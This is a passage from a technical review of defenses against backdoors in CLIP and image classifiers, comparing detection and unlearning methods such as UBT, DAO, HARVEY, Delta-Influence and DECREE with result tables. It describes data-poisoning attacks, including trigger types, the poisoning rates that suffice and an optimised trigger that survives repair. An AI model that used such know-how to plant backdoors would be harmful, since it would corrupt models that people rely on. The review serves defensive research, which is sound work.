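| Lowest similarity in clean CLIP | Blended | 814 of 1,500 | 54% | 8.1% | 99.41% |
| Lowest similarity in clean CLIP | Patch with true captions | 3 of 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 88.20% |
| Highest similarity in poisoned CLIP | Blended | 368 of 1,000 | 37% | 7.4% | 98.53% |
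| Highest similarity in poisoned CLIP | WaNet | 168 of 1,000 | 17% | 3.4% | 99.35% |

The clean model missed almost every patched image with a true caption because the attacker had put those patches only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, so the captions still matched the images.

Early learning leaves a signal in CLIP. The 5,000 selected pairs included 168 or 368 poisoned ones, while a random choice would have included about three. But the signal depends heavily on which training pass the defender uses. In a further test that flagged the top 10% of pairs, late passes worked well for a model with 75 poisoned pairs but badly for one with 1,000, and no single pass worked in every setting.

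Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure to the poisoned pairs that the detector missed, and this explanation fits the numbers. The 632 undetected Blended pairs make up 0.042% of the data, about 17 times the proportion at which an attack with 75 BadNets pairs succeeded 95% of the time. The detector would have needed a recall of more than 96% to get below that proportion. Increasing the weight of the penalty did not help.

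The 368 correctly flagged pairs might be enough for gradient ascent on a finished model without a retain set, but these experiments do not test that. The same list also contains 4,632 clean pairs, which were chosen because the model matches them unusually well. Forgetting them would probably reduce accuracy more than forgetting random pairs. The false positives from the clean CLIP are instead pairs whose captions fit badly, and a model may lose little accuracy by forgetting them.

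### CLIP as a judge of another model's data

Xu and colleagues use a trusted CLIP model to repair ordinary image classifiers. Their method, CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense (CGD), gives each training image $x$ with label $y$ two scores of the same form:

$$S(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

One score takes the probability from CLIP's zero-shot classification and the other from the suspect classifier after five passes of training. A high score from CLIP suggests a false label. A very low score from the classifier suggests a trigger, even if the label is correct, because the trigger makes the image unusually easy. CGD ranks the images on both scores and flags those in the top tenth for CLIP or the bottom tenth for the classifier. (The paper states its default thresholds in two ways, and these are the ones under which the flagged and clean groups do not overlap.)

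This rule flags between 10% and 20% of the images. When 5% of the images are poisoned, its precision can't exceed 50%, so at least half of the flagged images are clean. The unlearning step combines three terms: ordinary training on the images judged clean, gradient ascent on the flagged ones, and a term that pulls the classifier's predictions on the flagged images towards CLIP's. Xu and colleagues tested the terms separately and together on CIFAR-10.

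| Terms used | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Training on clean images | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| CLIP's predictions | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Ascent and clean images | 93.0% | 53.5% |
| Clean images and CLIP's predictions | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| All three | 93.1% | 0.1% |

Adding CLIP's predictions to the other two loss terms reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to 0.1%. These predictions give the model a plausible correct label to learn, which gradient ascent does not. They should also limit the harm when clean images are mistakenly selected for forgetting, since CLIP will often agree with their true labels. The experiment is less informative about gradient ascent on its own, because the ascent term had a weight of only 0.025 in the loss.

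Across eleven attacks, CGD reduced average ASR from 97.2% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. It failed when CLIP classified the images poorly. On SVHN, a ten-class dataset of house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, and one attack still worked every time after the repair. Planting a BadNets backdoor in the CLIP model that CGD relies on did not undermine the repair or transfer the backdoor to the classifier, though Xu and colleagues note that this simple trigger is also detectable from the classifier's own scores.

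To repair CLIP itself this way, a defender would need another trusted image-text model. Someone whose model was poisoned during fine-tuning could use the original CLIP. Poisoned examples would be harder to detect, though, because web captions often describe their images badly even without tampering. That may be why the clean CLIP in Bansal and colleagues' experiment missed more than a third of the poisoned examples.

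### Sparse neighbourhoods

The most accurate detector tested on CLIP comes from a study that deletes the suspects and retrains instead of unlearning them. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP on poisoned data, drew random batches of 2,048 pairs and measured how isolated each image's embedding was within its batch. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor is

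$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A value well above 1 means that $q$ has more empty space around it than its neighbours do. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on the local dimension of the data, which describes how quickly the number of points grows with distance.

Poisoned images stand out because the trigger moves them to a separate region, far from clean images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are almost always distant clean ones. Rarity can't be the full explanation, because at 5% a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, far more than the $k = 16$ neighbours used, and the scores still separated the two groups almost perfectly. At 10%, SLOF and DAO broke down, but they recovered when Huang and colleagues raised $k$ to 256.

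With a ResNet-50 as image encoder, a randomly chosen poisoned pair had a higher DAO score than a randomly chosen clean pair at least 97% of the time for every attack, and usually more than 99%. A forget set chosen by this score can still include clean pairs. Huang and colleagues give the share of clean pairs that a defender wrongly flags when the threshold catches 95% of poisoned pairs. Those shares imply the following for their 2.3 million training pairs:

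| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Clean pairs wrongly flagged | Length of list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.28% | 6,700 | 3% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 0.03% | 2,900 | 76% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 0.05% | 3,300 | 66% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 0.32% | 9,500 | 23% |
| Patch with true captions | 0.07% | 11.45% | 265,000 | 0.6% |

A defender could reasonably try to unlearn the Blended list, but the list for patches with true captions contains more than a tenth of the dataset and is almost entirely clean.

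Such lists are good enough for retraining. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new CLIP on the rest. ASR fell from 100% to zero for the patch, from 95% to zero for the patch with true captions, and to below 1% for most other attacks. It was still 9.6% for a photo-filter trigger called Nashville and 15% when three triggers had three different targets. Adding a self-supervised objective to the retraining brought both below 1%. Clean accuracy changed by one percentage point or less, even though most of the 230,000 deleted pairs were not poison. Some of the deleted pairs were useless for training, such as those with placeholder pictures for images that had disappeared from the web.

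The detector did worse with a ViT-B/16 as the image encoder. When 0.1% of the pairs contained a patch, DAO wrongly flagged 30% of the clean pairs at the same 95% recall, while the plain distance $d_k$ flagged only 6%. Huang and colleagues suggest finding the poisoned pairs with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. A forget set found this way could also help repair a different model trained on the same pairs. Training the ResNet-50 model takes about 100 GPU-hours, and scoring the dataset then takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

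### The birthday cake images

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without planting a backdoor. They noticed a group of similar images among the highest scores, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The group has 798 images, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is more than an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They suspected that these images had created one by accident.

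To check, they used trigger inversion, optimising a pattern and a mask so that any image carrying the pattern would match the cake caption. This pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images in their own model. For a public model that OpenCLIP had trained on 12 million web pairs, they recovered a pattern that worked on 98.92%.

The percentages overstate the evidence for a backdoor, because a model that picks the cake caption for a photograph with a cake pasted over it may just be recognising the cake. The search starts from one of the cake pictures, with a mask that covers the entire image. The test also adds the cake caption to ImageNet's classes as an extra option, according to Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, a copy of the instructions for the study's code. That copy gives the second figure as 98.8%.

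Huang and colleagues also checked whether their search would produce a working pattern for any caption. They repeated it for "a photo of great white shark" and got success rates of only 45.37% and 13.09% in two runs. But these runs started from random values rather than a picture of a shark, and the caption was a generic template rather than one repeated hundreds of times in the training data. A search that began with a shark photograph would be a fairer control. If the cake images do act as a backdoor, unlearning an attacker's poison would leave that backdoor in place, because nobody would have put those images in the forget set.

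### Learning the backdoor in order to filter it out

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, also filters and retrains, but uses unlearning to build the filter. It trains a model that is good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, then treats as poison any example that model classifies confidently. UBT likewise strengthens the backdoor before it selects pairs.

HARVEY first trains a model normally for 20 passes over the data and keeps the half with the lowest loss, which contains most of the poison. It then trains a new model on this half and performs gradient ascent on the other half, so that the model forgets how to classify clean images. HARVEY uses this model to split the whole dataset again, keeps the lowest-loss half of the suspected examples, and repeats. The split is stable after about ten rounds. Some clean images of the attacker's class are still mistaken for poison, because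 a model biased towards that class also gives them a low loss. HARVEY recovers many of these with the model from the first round, which can still classify some clean images.

HARVEY splits the data by scoring each example with $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label and $C$ is a constant, and putting the boundary at half the maximum score, where $p=0.5$. Zhao and Wressnegger found that clean accuracy was lower when they used the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, instead. But the two scores rank the examples identically, since both fall as $p$ rises. They set the cut-off for the ordinary loss at 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, so the difference in accuracy probably reflects the cut-off more than the choice of loss.

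On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poison rate of 10% in most tests, HARVEY's recall averaged 99.7% and its precision 66%. The false positives amount to about 6% of the clean images, but retraining without them barely reduced clean accuracy, which averaged 93.56%, against 93.73% with no defence. ASR averaged 0.85%. The lowest poison rate tested was 0.5%, on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker had put a trigger on every training image of one of the 200 classes. Recall was still 99% and precision 68%. Zhao and Wressnegger worked only with labelled images, so a version for CLIP would have to replace the label's probability with a measure of how well image and caption match.

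### Tracing poison from one misclassified image

Sometimes a defender learns of an attack because the model makes a strange mistake. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single test image that the model misclassifies because of the poison, and searches for the training examples responsible. Influence functions, the standard tool for this, estimate how much a training example contributed to the prediction by combining the gradients of the loss on the test image and on that example with the inverse of the Hessian.

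Influence scores alone are too noisy to identify poisoned examples reliably. With BadNets in CIFAR-10, a recent version called EK-FAC found 67% of the poisoned examples, but only 2.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Δ-Influence uses the change in scores after it gives the test image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours the image. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the influence of poisoned examples drops sharply, while that of clean examples shows no consistent trend. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags the examples whose influence drops in nearly all of them.

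| Dataset | Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Witches' Brew | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, including Witches' Brew, an attack with correct labels, for which recall was low. On CIFAR-10, deleting the 19.4% of the poison that Δ-Influence had found reduced the success rate to zero, while deleting the other 80.6% left it at 100%. Only a small share of the poisoned images made the attack work, so recall understates how good the list was. With the faint pattern, however, a defender has to remove nearly all of the poisoned images.

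False positives can lower accuracy even when the defender retrains the model. On Imagenette, with 10% of the images poisoned by BadNets, plain EK-FAC had 22% precision, so it flagged about 45% of the training set. The retrained model reached 68.7% accuracy. Δ-Influence had 49% precision and flagged about 20% of the training set, and the retrained model reached 79.7% accuracy. Starting Δ-Influence from ten misclassified images instead of one raised its precision to 67% but hardly changed accuracy.

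Li and colleagues then gave the same lists to several unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on the unflagged data removed the poison about as well as retraining and preserved accuracy. Scrub, which uses gradient ascent, and SSD, which shrinks weights, also removed the poison, but accuracy dropped considerably because the lists contained so many clean images. Li concludes from the work with shallow transformers that ascent can succeed without a precise list, but Scrub's drop in accuracy shows that this isn't true of every method that uses ascent. Fine-tuning could succeed here because the lists had caught the poison that mattered. It failed in Goel and colleagues' benchmark, where much of the poison remained in the retain set.

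Like RELOAD, Δ-Influence would be hard to apply to CLIP, because influence functions need a separate loss for each training example.

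## The UBT experiments: selection by overfitting, forgetting by token

Bansal and colleagues failed to unlearn CLIP backdoors because their lists of suspects were mostly clean pairs and missed much of the poison. UBT, the method of Liu and colleagues, starts with the same kind of list but keeps only about 71 pairs from it. The poisoned pairs it misses can't restore the backdoor because the forgetting step never trains the repaired model on the remaining data.

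### Finding 71 pairs among 500,000

The defender needs the training set, the poisoned model and a clean CLIP, such as the one OpenAI released. The clean model scores how similar the image and caption are in every pair, and the lowest-scoring 1%, or 5,000 pairs, become the suspects. Bansal and colleagues used the same rule with a longer list and still missed more than a third of the poisoned pairs. Even if all 1,500 poisoned pairs are among the 5,000 suspects, the other 70% are clean.

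To separate the two kinds, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the poisoned model for five passes with the loss

$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{i\in D_s}\big(\langle I_i,T_i\rangle-1\big)^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_n)$$

where $D_s$ is the set of suspects and $D_n$ the other 495,000 pairs. The first term pulls the image and caption of every suspect pair together. On its own, it raised the similarity of clean and poisoned suspects alike, and their scores stayed close.

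The second term is the ordinary CLIP loss, which limits the overfitting. To match a badly captioned clean image to its caption, the model has to distort its representations of ordinary images and words, which raises the loss on the 495,000 pairs. Fitting poisoned pairs probably raises it less, because the model already links the trigger to bananas. $D_n$ also contains the poisoned pairs that the clean CLIP missed. Training on them would do harm in a repair, but it helps here because the aim is to strengthen the backdoor in a copy that the defender uses only for scoring.

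In a run with 1,000 BadNets pairs, the poisoned suspects ended with a mean similarity of about 0.94 and the clean ones with about 0.76. The 71 suspects with the highest scores form the forget set. They make up 0.014% of the training data. If all of them carry the trigger, they make up less than 5% of the usual 1,500 poisoned pairs.

The two means don't show how pure the top of the ranking is. That run had at least 4,000 clean suspects, and if 1% of them scored as high as the best poisoned pairs, at least 40 clean pairs could be among the 71 selected. Liu and colleagues support the separation with plots of the scores rather than a count of how many of the 71 carried the trigger. Better, though indirect, evidence of purity is that forgetting the selected pairs removes the backdoor.

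### Recombining the pairs and shortening the captions

Liu and colleagues select 71 pairs because the next step joins each selected image to each selected caption. They want 5,000 combinations, which is 1% of the training set, and $\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx 71$ pairs give $71^2=5{,}041$.

If all 71 pairs are poisoned, every combination of image and caption follows the attacker's rule, because every image has the trigger and every caption names a banana. If 35 of the 71 are clean, only 26% of the combinations pair a triggered image with a banana caption, so the forgetting step has far fewer examples of the backdoor to unlearn. But clean images are paired with their own captions in just 35 of the 5,041 combinations, or 0.7%, whereas without recombination such matches would make up about half of the forget set. By this count, clean pairs in the forget set should weaken the repair more than they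 damage the model's ordinary knowledge.

The method then shortens the captions. An attribution technique estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the match between image and caption, and the method keeps only tokens that score above 0.1. The caption "a young girl sitting beside baskets of fruit and eating a banana" becomes "baskets fruit banana". Without this step, the model would also learn that "girl" and "sitting" do not belong with the image, although these words are unrelated to the backdoor. The step is imperfect because it keeps "baskets" and "fruit", which are also unrelated. Liu and colleagues shorten captions instead of masking parts of the image because Blended and SIG triggers, unlike a patch, cover the whole image.

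It is unclear which pairs UBT uses. Its formula adds the shortened captions to the full ones, which gives about 10,000 pairs, but its step-by-step algorithm lists only the 5,041 combinations and leaves out the shortening.

Forgetting starts again from the poisoned model and lowers the average cosine similarity of these pairs over five passes. In batches of 64, the 5,041 combinations give about 400 weight updates, at ten times the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. The loss has no retain term. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) warns against losses whose direction of forgetting is ambiguous, because CLIP may forget the unwanted data by learning other meaningless patterns, which corrupts the structure of its embeddings. The warning seems to apply to UBT, whose loss pushes a triggered image away from "banana" without specifying where it should go.

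### Results

Liu and colleagues tested five attacks on CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, using the usual 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000.

| Trigger | CA before | CA after | Points lost | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 62.61 | 61.51 | 1.10 | 80.92 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 62.58 | 60.60 | 1.98 | 97.99 | 0.08 |
| SIG | 62.77 | 62.70 | 0.07 | 90.90 | 0.27 |
| SSBA | 62.77 | 62.20 | 0.57 | 66.22 | 4.33 |
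| TrojVQA | 62.45 | 62.13 | 0.32 | 96.19 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy (CA) fell by 0.8 points on average, so the models kept 98.7% of it. Liu and colleagues report one figure per attack and no measure of spread, so the difference between SIG and Blended may be partly due to chance. SSBA was the hardest to remove, and they suggest this is because its trigger is better hidden. Another reason may be that the selected images don't all show the same pattern.

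Liu and colleagues planted these shallow backdoors in three passes, and the poisoned models' CA stayed within 0.25 points of the original CLIP's 62.69%. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted theirs in ten passes, which lowered CA by 1.7 to 2.0 points. UBT's smaller losses may therefore be due to backdoors that were easier to remove as well as to a better method.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the repaired models were from a model they had trained without the poison. For BadNets, the KL divergence from this reference was 0.035 before the repair and 0.074 after. It rose for all four triggers they measured, though only to 0.039 for SIG. They presumably compared outputs on clean images, since a backdoored model would differ greatly from a clean one on triggered images. If so, the repair removed the backdoor but moved the model's behaviour on clean images further from the reference.

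The other tests used BadNets. On six more datasets, each with its own target label, attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.02% or less. CIFAR-10 lost the most clean accuracy, from 90.27% to 87.99%, while Food101 gained 0.7 points. UBT also worked for retrieval, where the model matches images and captions from a large collection. The attack's success fell from 80.8% to 0.1% on Flickr30K and from 67.76% to 0.06% on COCO, while clean retrieval scores dropped by 0.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

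Liu and colleagues then varied the number of poisoned pairs. Across six counts, ASR ranged from 67% to 89% before the repair and never exceeded 0.08% afterwards. In a second test, with training sets of 250,000 to 1 million pairs, ASR after the repair was at most 0.46%. They write that this test kept the poisoning rate fixed, but the table's caption gives a fixed count of 1,500, so the poisoning rate in the largest set is uncertain.

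The repair took 7,402 seconds, about two hours, while the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor took 47 minutes. Selection probably took most of the repair time, because its five passes over the whole training set in batches of 64 require about 39,000 updates, a hundred times as many as the forgetting step.

### What the token step adds

*Unlearning Backdoor Threats* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, March 2024), an earlier account of the method, tests it with full and shortened captions. Each cell gives CA, then ASR.

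| Trigger | Full captions | Shortened captions |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 61.29 / 0.01 | 61.51 / 0.00 |
| Blended | 60.81 / 0.16 | 60.56 / 0.08 |
| SIG | 62.72 / 0.25 | 62.70 / 0.27 |
| SSBA | 62.20 / 4.33 | 62.14 / 2.81 |

The token step is meant to protect clean accuracy, but with shortened captions CA was higher only for BadNets, by 0.22 points, and slightly lower for the other three triggers. The only sizeable change is SSBA's lower ASR. These small CA differences could come from the random seed alone, so the figures give little reason to think the step matters much.

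Masking the images did not help either. When Liu and colleagues kept only the image regions that the attribution technique scored highly, BadNets ended at 61.20% CA and 0.15% ASR, slightly worse on both measures than without masking. For Blended, CA fell to 59.90%. The technique could locate visible patches but not triggers spread across the image.

The repair therefore seems to depend mostly on choosing the right pairs, as Liu and colleagues also argue. Their ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) compare the similarity scores with and without the brake, but not the resulting repairs, so they do not show how much each part of the selection contributes to them. A direct test would be to make the model forget 71 pairs chosen by the clean CLIP alone, and another would be to make it forget the 71 selected pairs without recombining them.

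### Pure and impure forget sets

For comparison, Liu and colleagues adapted ABL to CLIP by using the whole list of suspected examples as the forget set. At least 70% of such a list is clean.

| Repair | BadNets (CA / ASR) | Blended (CA / ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.61 / 80.92 | 62.58 / 97.99 |
| Adapted ABL | 51.55 / 89.63 | 50.67 / 99.95 |
| Adapted ABL, shortened captions | 51.57 / 89.56 | 50.69 / 99.94 |
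| UBT | 61.51 / 0.00 | 60.60 / 0.08 |

Adapted ABL lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 12 points and left the backdoors stronger than before. Shortening the captions made almost no difference, so removing words can't make up for a bad choice of pairs.

The two methods differ in more than the purity of their forget sets. Liu and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the clean pairs in ABL's forget set, but they attribute the higher ASR partly to the poison left in the other 495,000 pairs, on which ABL continues to train. UBT has no such retain set. ABL also ran for ten passes instead of five, at a tenth of UBT's learning rate. To isolate the effect of purity, one would apply UBT's forgetting step unchanged to 71 suspects drawn at random.

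In the known-trigger experiments of Abdelraheem and colleagues, gradient ascent usually worked without a retain set, which supports the idea that a pure forget set is enough. But ascent left the ASR of BadNets at 7.95%, while UBT with full captions reached 0.01%. UBT may have done better because it lowers each pair's similarity directly, which avoids the cancellation that theory predicts for ascent on a batch of banana captions. But UBT also made many more updates and was tested on a more lightly planted backdoor, so the loss function may not explain the gap.

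### What the defender must have

UBT requires the poisoned training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, object that defenders rarely have any of it and often have only the suspect model. UBT suits the platform operator Liu and colleagues have in mind, but someone who has downloaded a finished model can't use it.

The defender also needs a CLIP known to be clean, and could use that model instead unless the backdoored one learned something valuable from fine-tuning. Even then, the defender could delete a generous share of suspicious pairs and fine-tune the clean CLIP again, which would take about 47 minutes in this setup. But the deletion would have to remove nearly all the poison, while UBT needs to find only a small part of it, so UBT has an advantage when detection is poor.

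Detection can also fail when the poisoned pairs have true captions. Bansal and colleagues found that a clean CLIP misses almost all such pairs, which would leave the overfitting step with almost nothing to find.

UBT bases the size of its forget set on an assumed minimum number of poisoned pairs. Liu and colleagues expect an attacker to use more than $\sqrt{0.01\,|D|}$ poisoned pairs, where $|D|$ is the size of the training set, because fewer would make the attack unreliable. This minimum is 71 for a training set of 500,000 pairs and 173 for 3 million. But Bansal and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned pairs for a working backdoor in a set of 3 million. Against their attack, UBT's forget set would contain at least 98 clean pairs.

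The defender must also decide whether to unlearn anything. If the training data contain no poison, the forget set will consist of clean pairs. Liu and colleagues propose checking the scores of the selected pairs first, because those from a poisoned model should be higher and closer together. They report that UBT left the accuracy of a clean model at 62.69%, but this is because they didn't proceed with unlearning after the check. One correct decision isn't enough to estimate the check's error rate or the damage a wrong decision would cause.

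### Discrepancies between the 2024 versions

The March and September accounts differ on several details that someone reproducing the method would need. In the March account, the overfitting loss contains $(\langle I_i,T_i\rangle+1)^2$. Minimising this would push image and caption in opposite directions, although the text describes raising their similarity. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, and a version Liang and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR already has a minus sign.

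The results for SSBA also changed. The March paper reports 62.14% CA and 2.81% ASR for UBT, and 62.20% and 4.33% for the variant with full captions. In September, Liu and colleagues gave the variant's numbers as UBT's. Most likely somebody copied the wrong row, in which case UBT did better against SSBA than the September table suggests.

The two accounts describe the token step in opposite ways. In the March account, the method forgets the less influential words, while in the September account it keeps the more influential ones in the forget set. The September examples, which all keep the word "banana", fit the second description. The stated number of forgetting passes also rose from three to five, yet the results for BadNets and SIG stayed the same to two decimals. Changing the number of passes would normally alter the results slightly, so one of the stated settings is probably wrong.

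### A later test with optimised triggers

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested UBT on CLIP with a different image encoder, the convolutional ResNet-50. They again poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs. Their attacks include BadCLIP, which Liu and colleagues had not tried, and a newer optimised trigger, BadCLIP++.

| Trigger | CA before | CA after | Points lost | ASR before | ASR after |
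|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.67 | 54.52 | 4.15 | 97.00 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 58.69 | 56.28 | 2.41 | 99.62 | 0.08 |
| WaNet | 58.42 | 50.12 | 8.30 | 98.37 | 0.00 |
| SIG | 58.45 | 50.02 | 8.43 | 89.48 | 0.27 |
| SSBA | 58.48 | 57.02 | 1.46 | 50.28 | 4.33 |
| TrojVQA | 58.60 | 53.01 | 5.59 | 98.25 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP | 58.60 | 53.38 | 5.22 | 98.81 | 0.02 |
| BadCLIP++ | 58.92 | 57.20 | 1.72 | 99.99 | 98.67 |

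UBT removed every backdoor except BadCLIP++, but it reduced clean accuracy much more than in 2024. The average loss across all 13 attacks tested was 4.4 points. For SIG, the loss was 8.43 points, compared with the 0.07 that Liu and colleagues found. The type of encoder may explain part of the difference, since TBAR also tended to lose more accuracy on a convolutional network.

The test is not independent, because Siyuan Liang took part in both studies. Some of its numbers are also suspicious. The final ASRs for BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA are identical to those in the September 2024 study to two decimal places, although the encoder and the initial success rates differ. The BadNets match means little, since many repairs bring the ASR to zero. The other three matches are hard to explain by chance, and the values may have been carried over from the older table. The clean accuracies do not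 match in this way.

Liang, Jing and colleagues also applied the repairs to a clean model with an accuracy of 59.69%. UBT lowered this to 59.12%, so the prior check either was not part of their procedure or did not prevent the repair. The model lost only 0.57 points even though the forget set must have been entirely clean. This small loss fits the count of recombined pairs, in which clean images rarely appear with their own captions. Adapted ABL lowered the same model's accuracy to 47.21%. Removing a backdoor can't have caused this loss, but some of it may come from the ten further passes of training rather than from the forgetting.

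BadCLIP++ is the most serious counterexample to UBT. Its captions still partly describe the images, which should make the poisoned pairs harder for a clean CLIP to detect. Liang, Jing and colleagues found that VDC, a detector that asks a vision-language model whether image and caption agree, caught 58% of these pairs but 85% to 89% of those from most other attacks. Harder detection can't be the whole explanation, because UBT removed the BadCLIP backdoor even though VDC caught only 64% of its pairs. BadCLIP++ also trains the model so that later weight changes disturb the backdoor less. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that UBT may have forgotten the wrong pairs, as it did in the clean model. Distinguishing this from a failure of the forgetting step would require counting the poisoned pairs in the forget set.

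Tests of UBT by other groups would help, but recent comparisons tend to leave it out. *GARD* (2026) covers BadCLIP and other optimised triggers on ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50, and compares its own repair method with four others that work from clean data. It does not include UBT, which needs the poisoned training set.

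## Experiments with reconstructed triggers instead of poisoned data

A defender who has only a finished model and some clean images can't use UBT but can try trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger pattern from the model. The defender adds this pattern to the clean images and pairs them with captions naming the class the model then predicts. These pairs form a proxy forget set that contains no real poisoned data. How well the repair works depends on how closely the pattern imitates the attacker's trigger.

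### How DECREE finds a pattern

Inversion methods for ordinary classifiers try each class in turn, looking for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. CLIP has no fixed list of classes to try. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem with DECREE, which looks for a pattern that gives different images similar embeddings, whatever the target is. They had compared the embeddings of 1,024 small photographs in a clean and a backdoored image encoder. The trigger raised the average cosine similarity between photographs from 0.24 to 0.99 in the backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in the clean one.

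DECREE optimises a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$$

The search then solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

where $E$ is the image encoder and $N$ the number of images in a batch. In words, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes all the images in the batch nearly identical to the encoder. (Feng and colleagues print the mask the other way round, as the share of the original pixel that survives, but minimising that would enlarge the pattern.) A clean encoder needs a large pattern to reach 0.99. DECREE therefore reports a backdoor if the pattern's size is less than 10% of the largest possible.

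Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. Among CLIP encoders where the attacker's target was a caption, it detected 33 of 36 backdoored models and flagged none of the 12 clean ones. They warn that it may miss triggers that spread over the whole image.

### From pattern to forget set

Abdelraheem and colleagues combined DECREE with TBAR. They ran DECREE on each backdoored CLIP model, added the recovered pattern to clean images, and checked which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the model predicted. They treated that class as the presumed target and wrote captions for it using standard templates such as "a photo of a banana". They then applied TBAR and gradient ascent as they would with a known trigger.

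The recovered patterns work as triggers but don't replicate the original ones. For BadNets on ViT-B/32, the pattern is at least four times the size of the real patch, which covers 0.5% of the image. A smaller pattern is stronger evidence of a backdoor. On ViT-B/32, DECREE's pattern measured 14.7% of the maximum for the untouched CLIP, 2.1% for BadNets, 4.5% for Blended and 9.2% for WaNet. Abdelraheem and colleagues describe the backdoored models' patterns as an order of magnitude smaller than the clean model's, but the WaNet pattern is only about a third smaller and just below the 10% threshold. The gap was much wider on ViT-L/14, where the pattern measured 30.1% for the clean model and at most 4.4% for the backdoored ones.

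### When to stop without the real trigger

A defender with a proxy can measure the proxy's success rate, but not that of the attacker's trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that increasing TBAR's coefficient $\alpha$ only until the proxy's success rate reaches zero stops too early, because the real attack success rate (ASR) keeps falling as $\alpha$ increases further.

For example, suppose "banana" leads every other class by 4 logits, both on images with the proxy and on images with the real trigger. Because the task vector comes from training on the proxy, each unit of $\alpha$ might reduce the lead by 1 on images with the proxy but by only 0.6 on images with the real trigger. At $\alpha=4$ the proxy no longer works, but "banana" still leads by 1.6 on images with the real trigger, so the attack still succeeds. The defender has to continue to about $\alpha=6.7$ and can't tell when they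 have reached it.

Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore kept raising $\alpha$ for a fixed number of steps, typically ten, after the proxy had failed. They stopped sooner if clean accuracy (CA) fell below a preset floor, which was 90% of the backdoored model's accuracy for ViT-B/32 and 98% for ViT-L/14. They applied the same floors to gradient ascent. Each result in the table gives CA and then ASR, in per cent.

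| Model | Trigger | CA before repair | CA floor | Ascent with proxy | TBAR with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNets | 61.69 | 55.52 | 60.41 / 8.30 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.39 | 55.25 | 56.92 / 76.40 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.32 | 55.19 | 60.22 / 35.67 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNets | 74.89 | 73.39 | 74.38 / 49.32 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.76 | 73.26 | 74.75 / 99.93 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
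| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.76 | 73.26 | 74.12 / 0.00 | 74.42 / 0.00 |

TBAR brought ASR to 1.2% or less in five of the six cases, while ascent did so in only one. The gap is much larger than with known triggers, where both methods nearly always succeeded. Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute it to the fixed direction of a task vector, which limits how far the repair can stray when the proxy is imperfect. In their plots over successive training passes, ascent with a proxy often removed the backdoor, but with such a large loss of clean accuracy that the models were ruled out by the accuracy floor. This may explain the Blended row for ViT-L/14, where ascent left ASR and clean accuracy almost unchanged. One more pass might have pushed clean accuracy below the floor.

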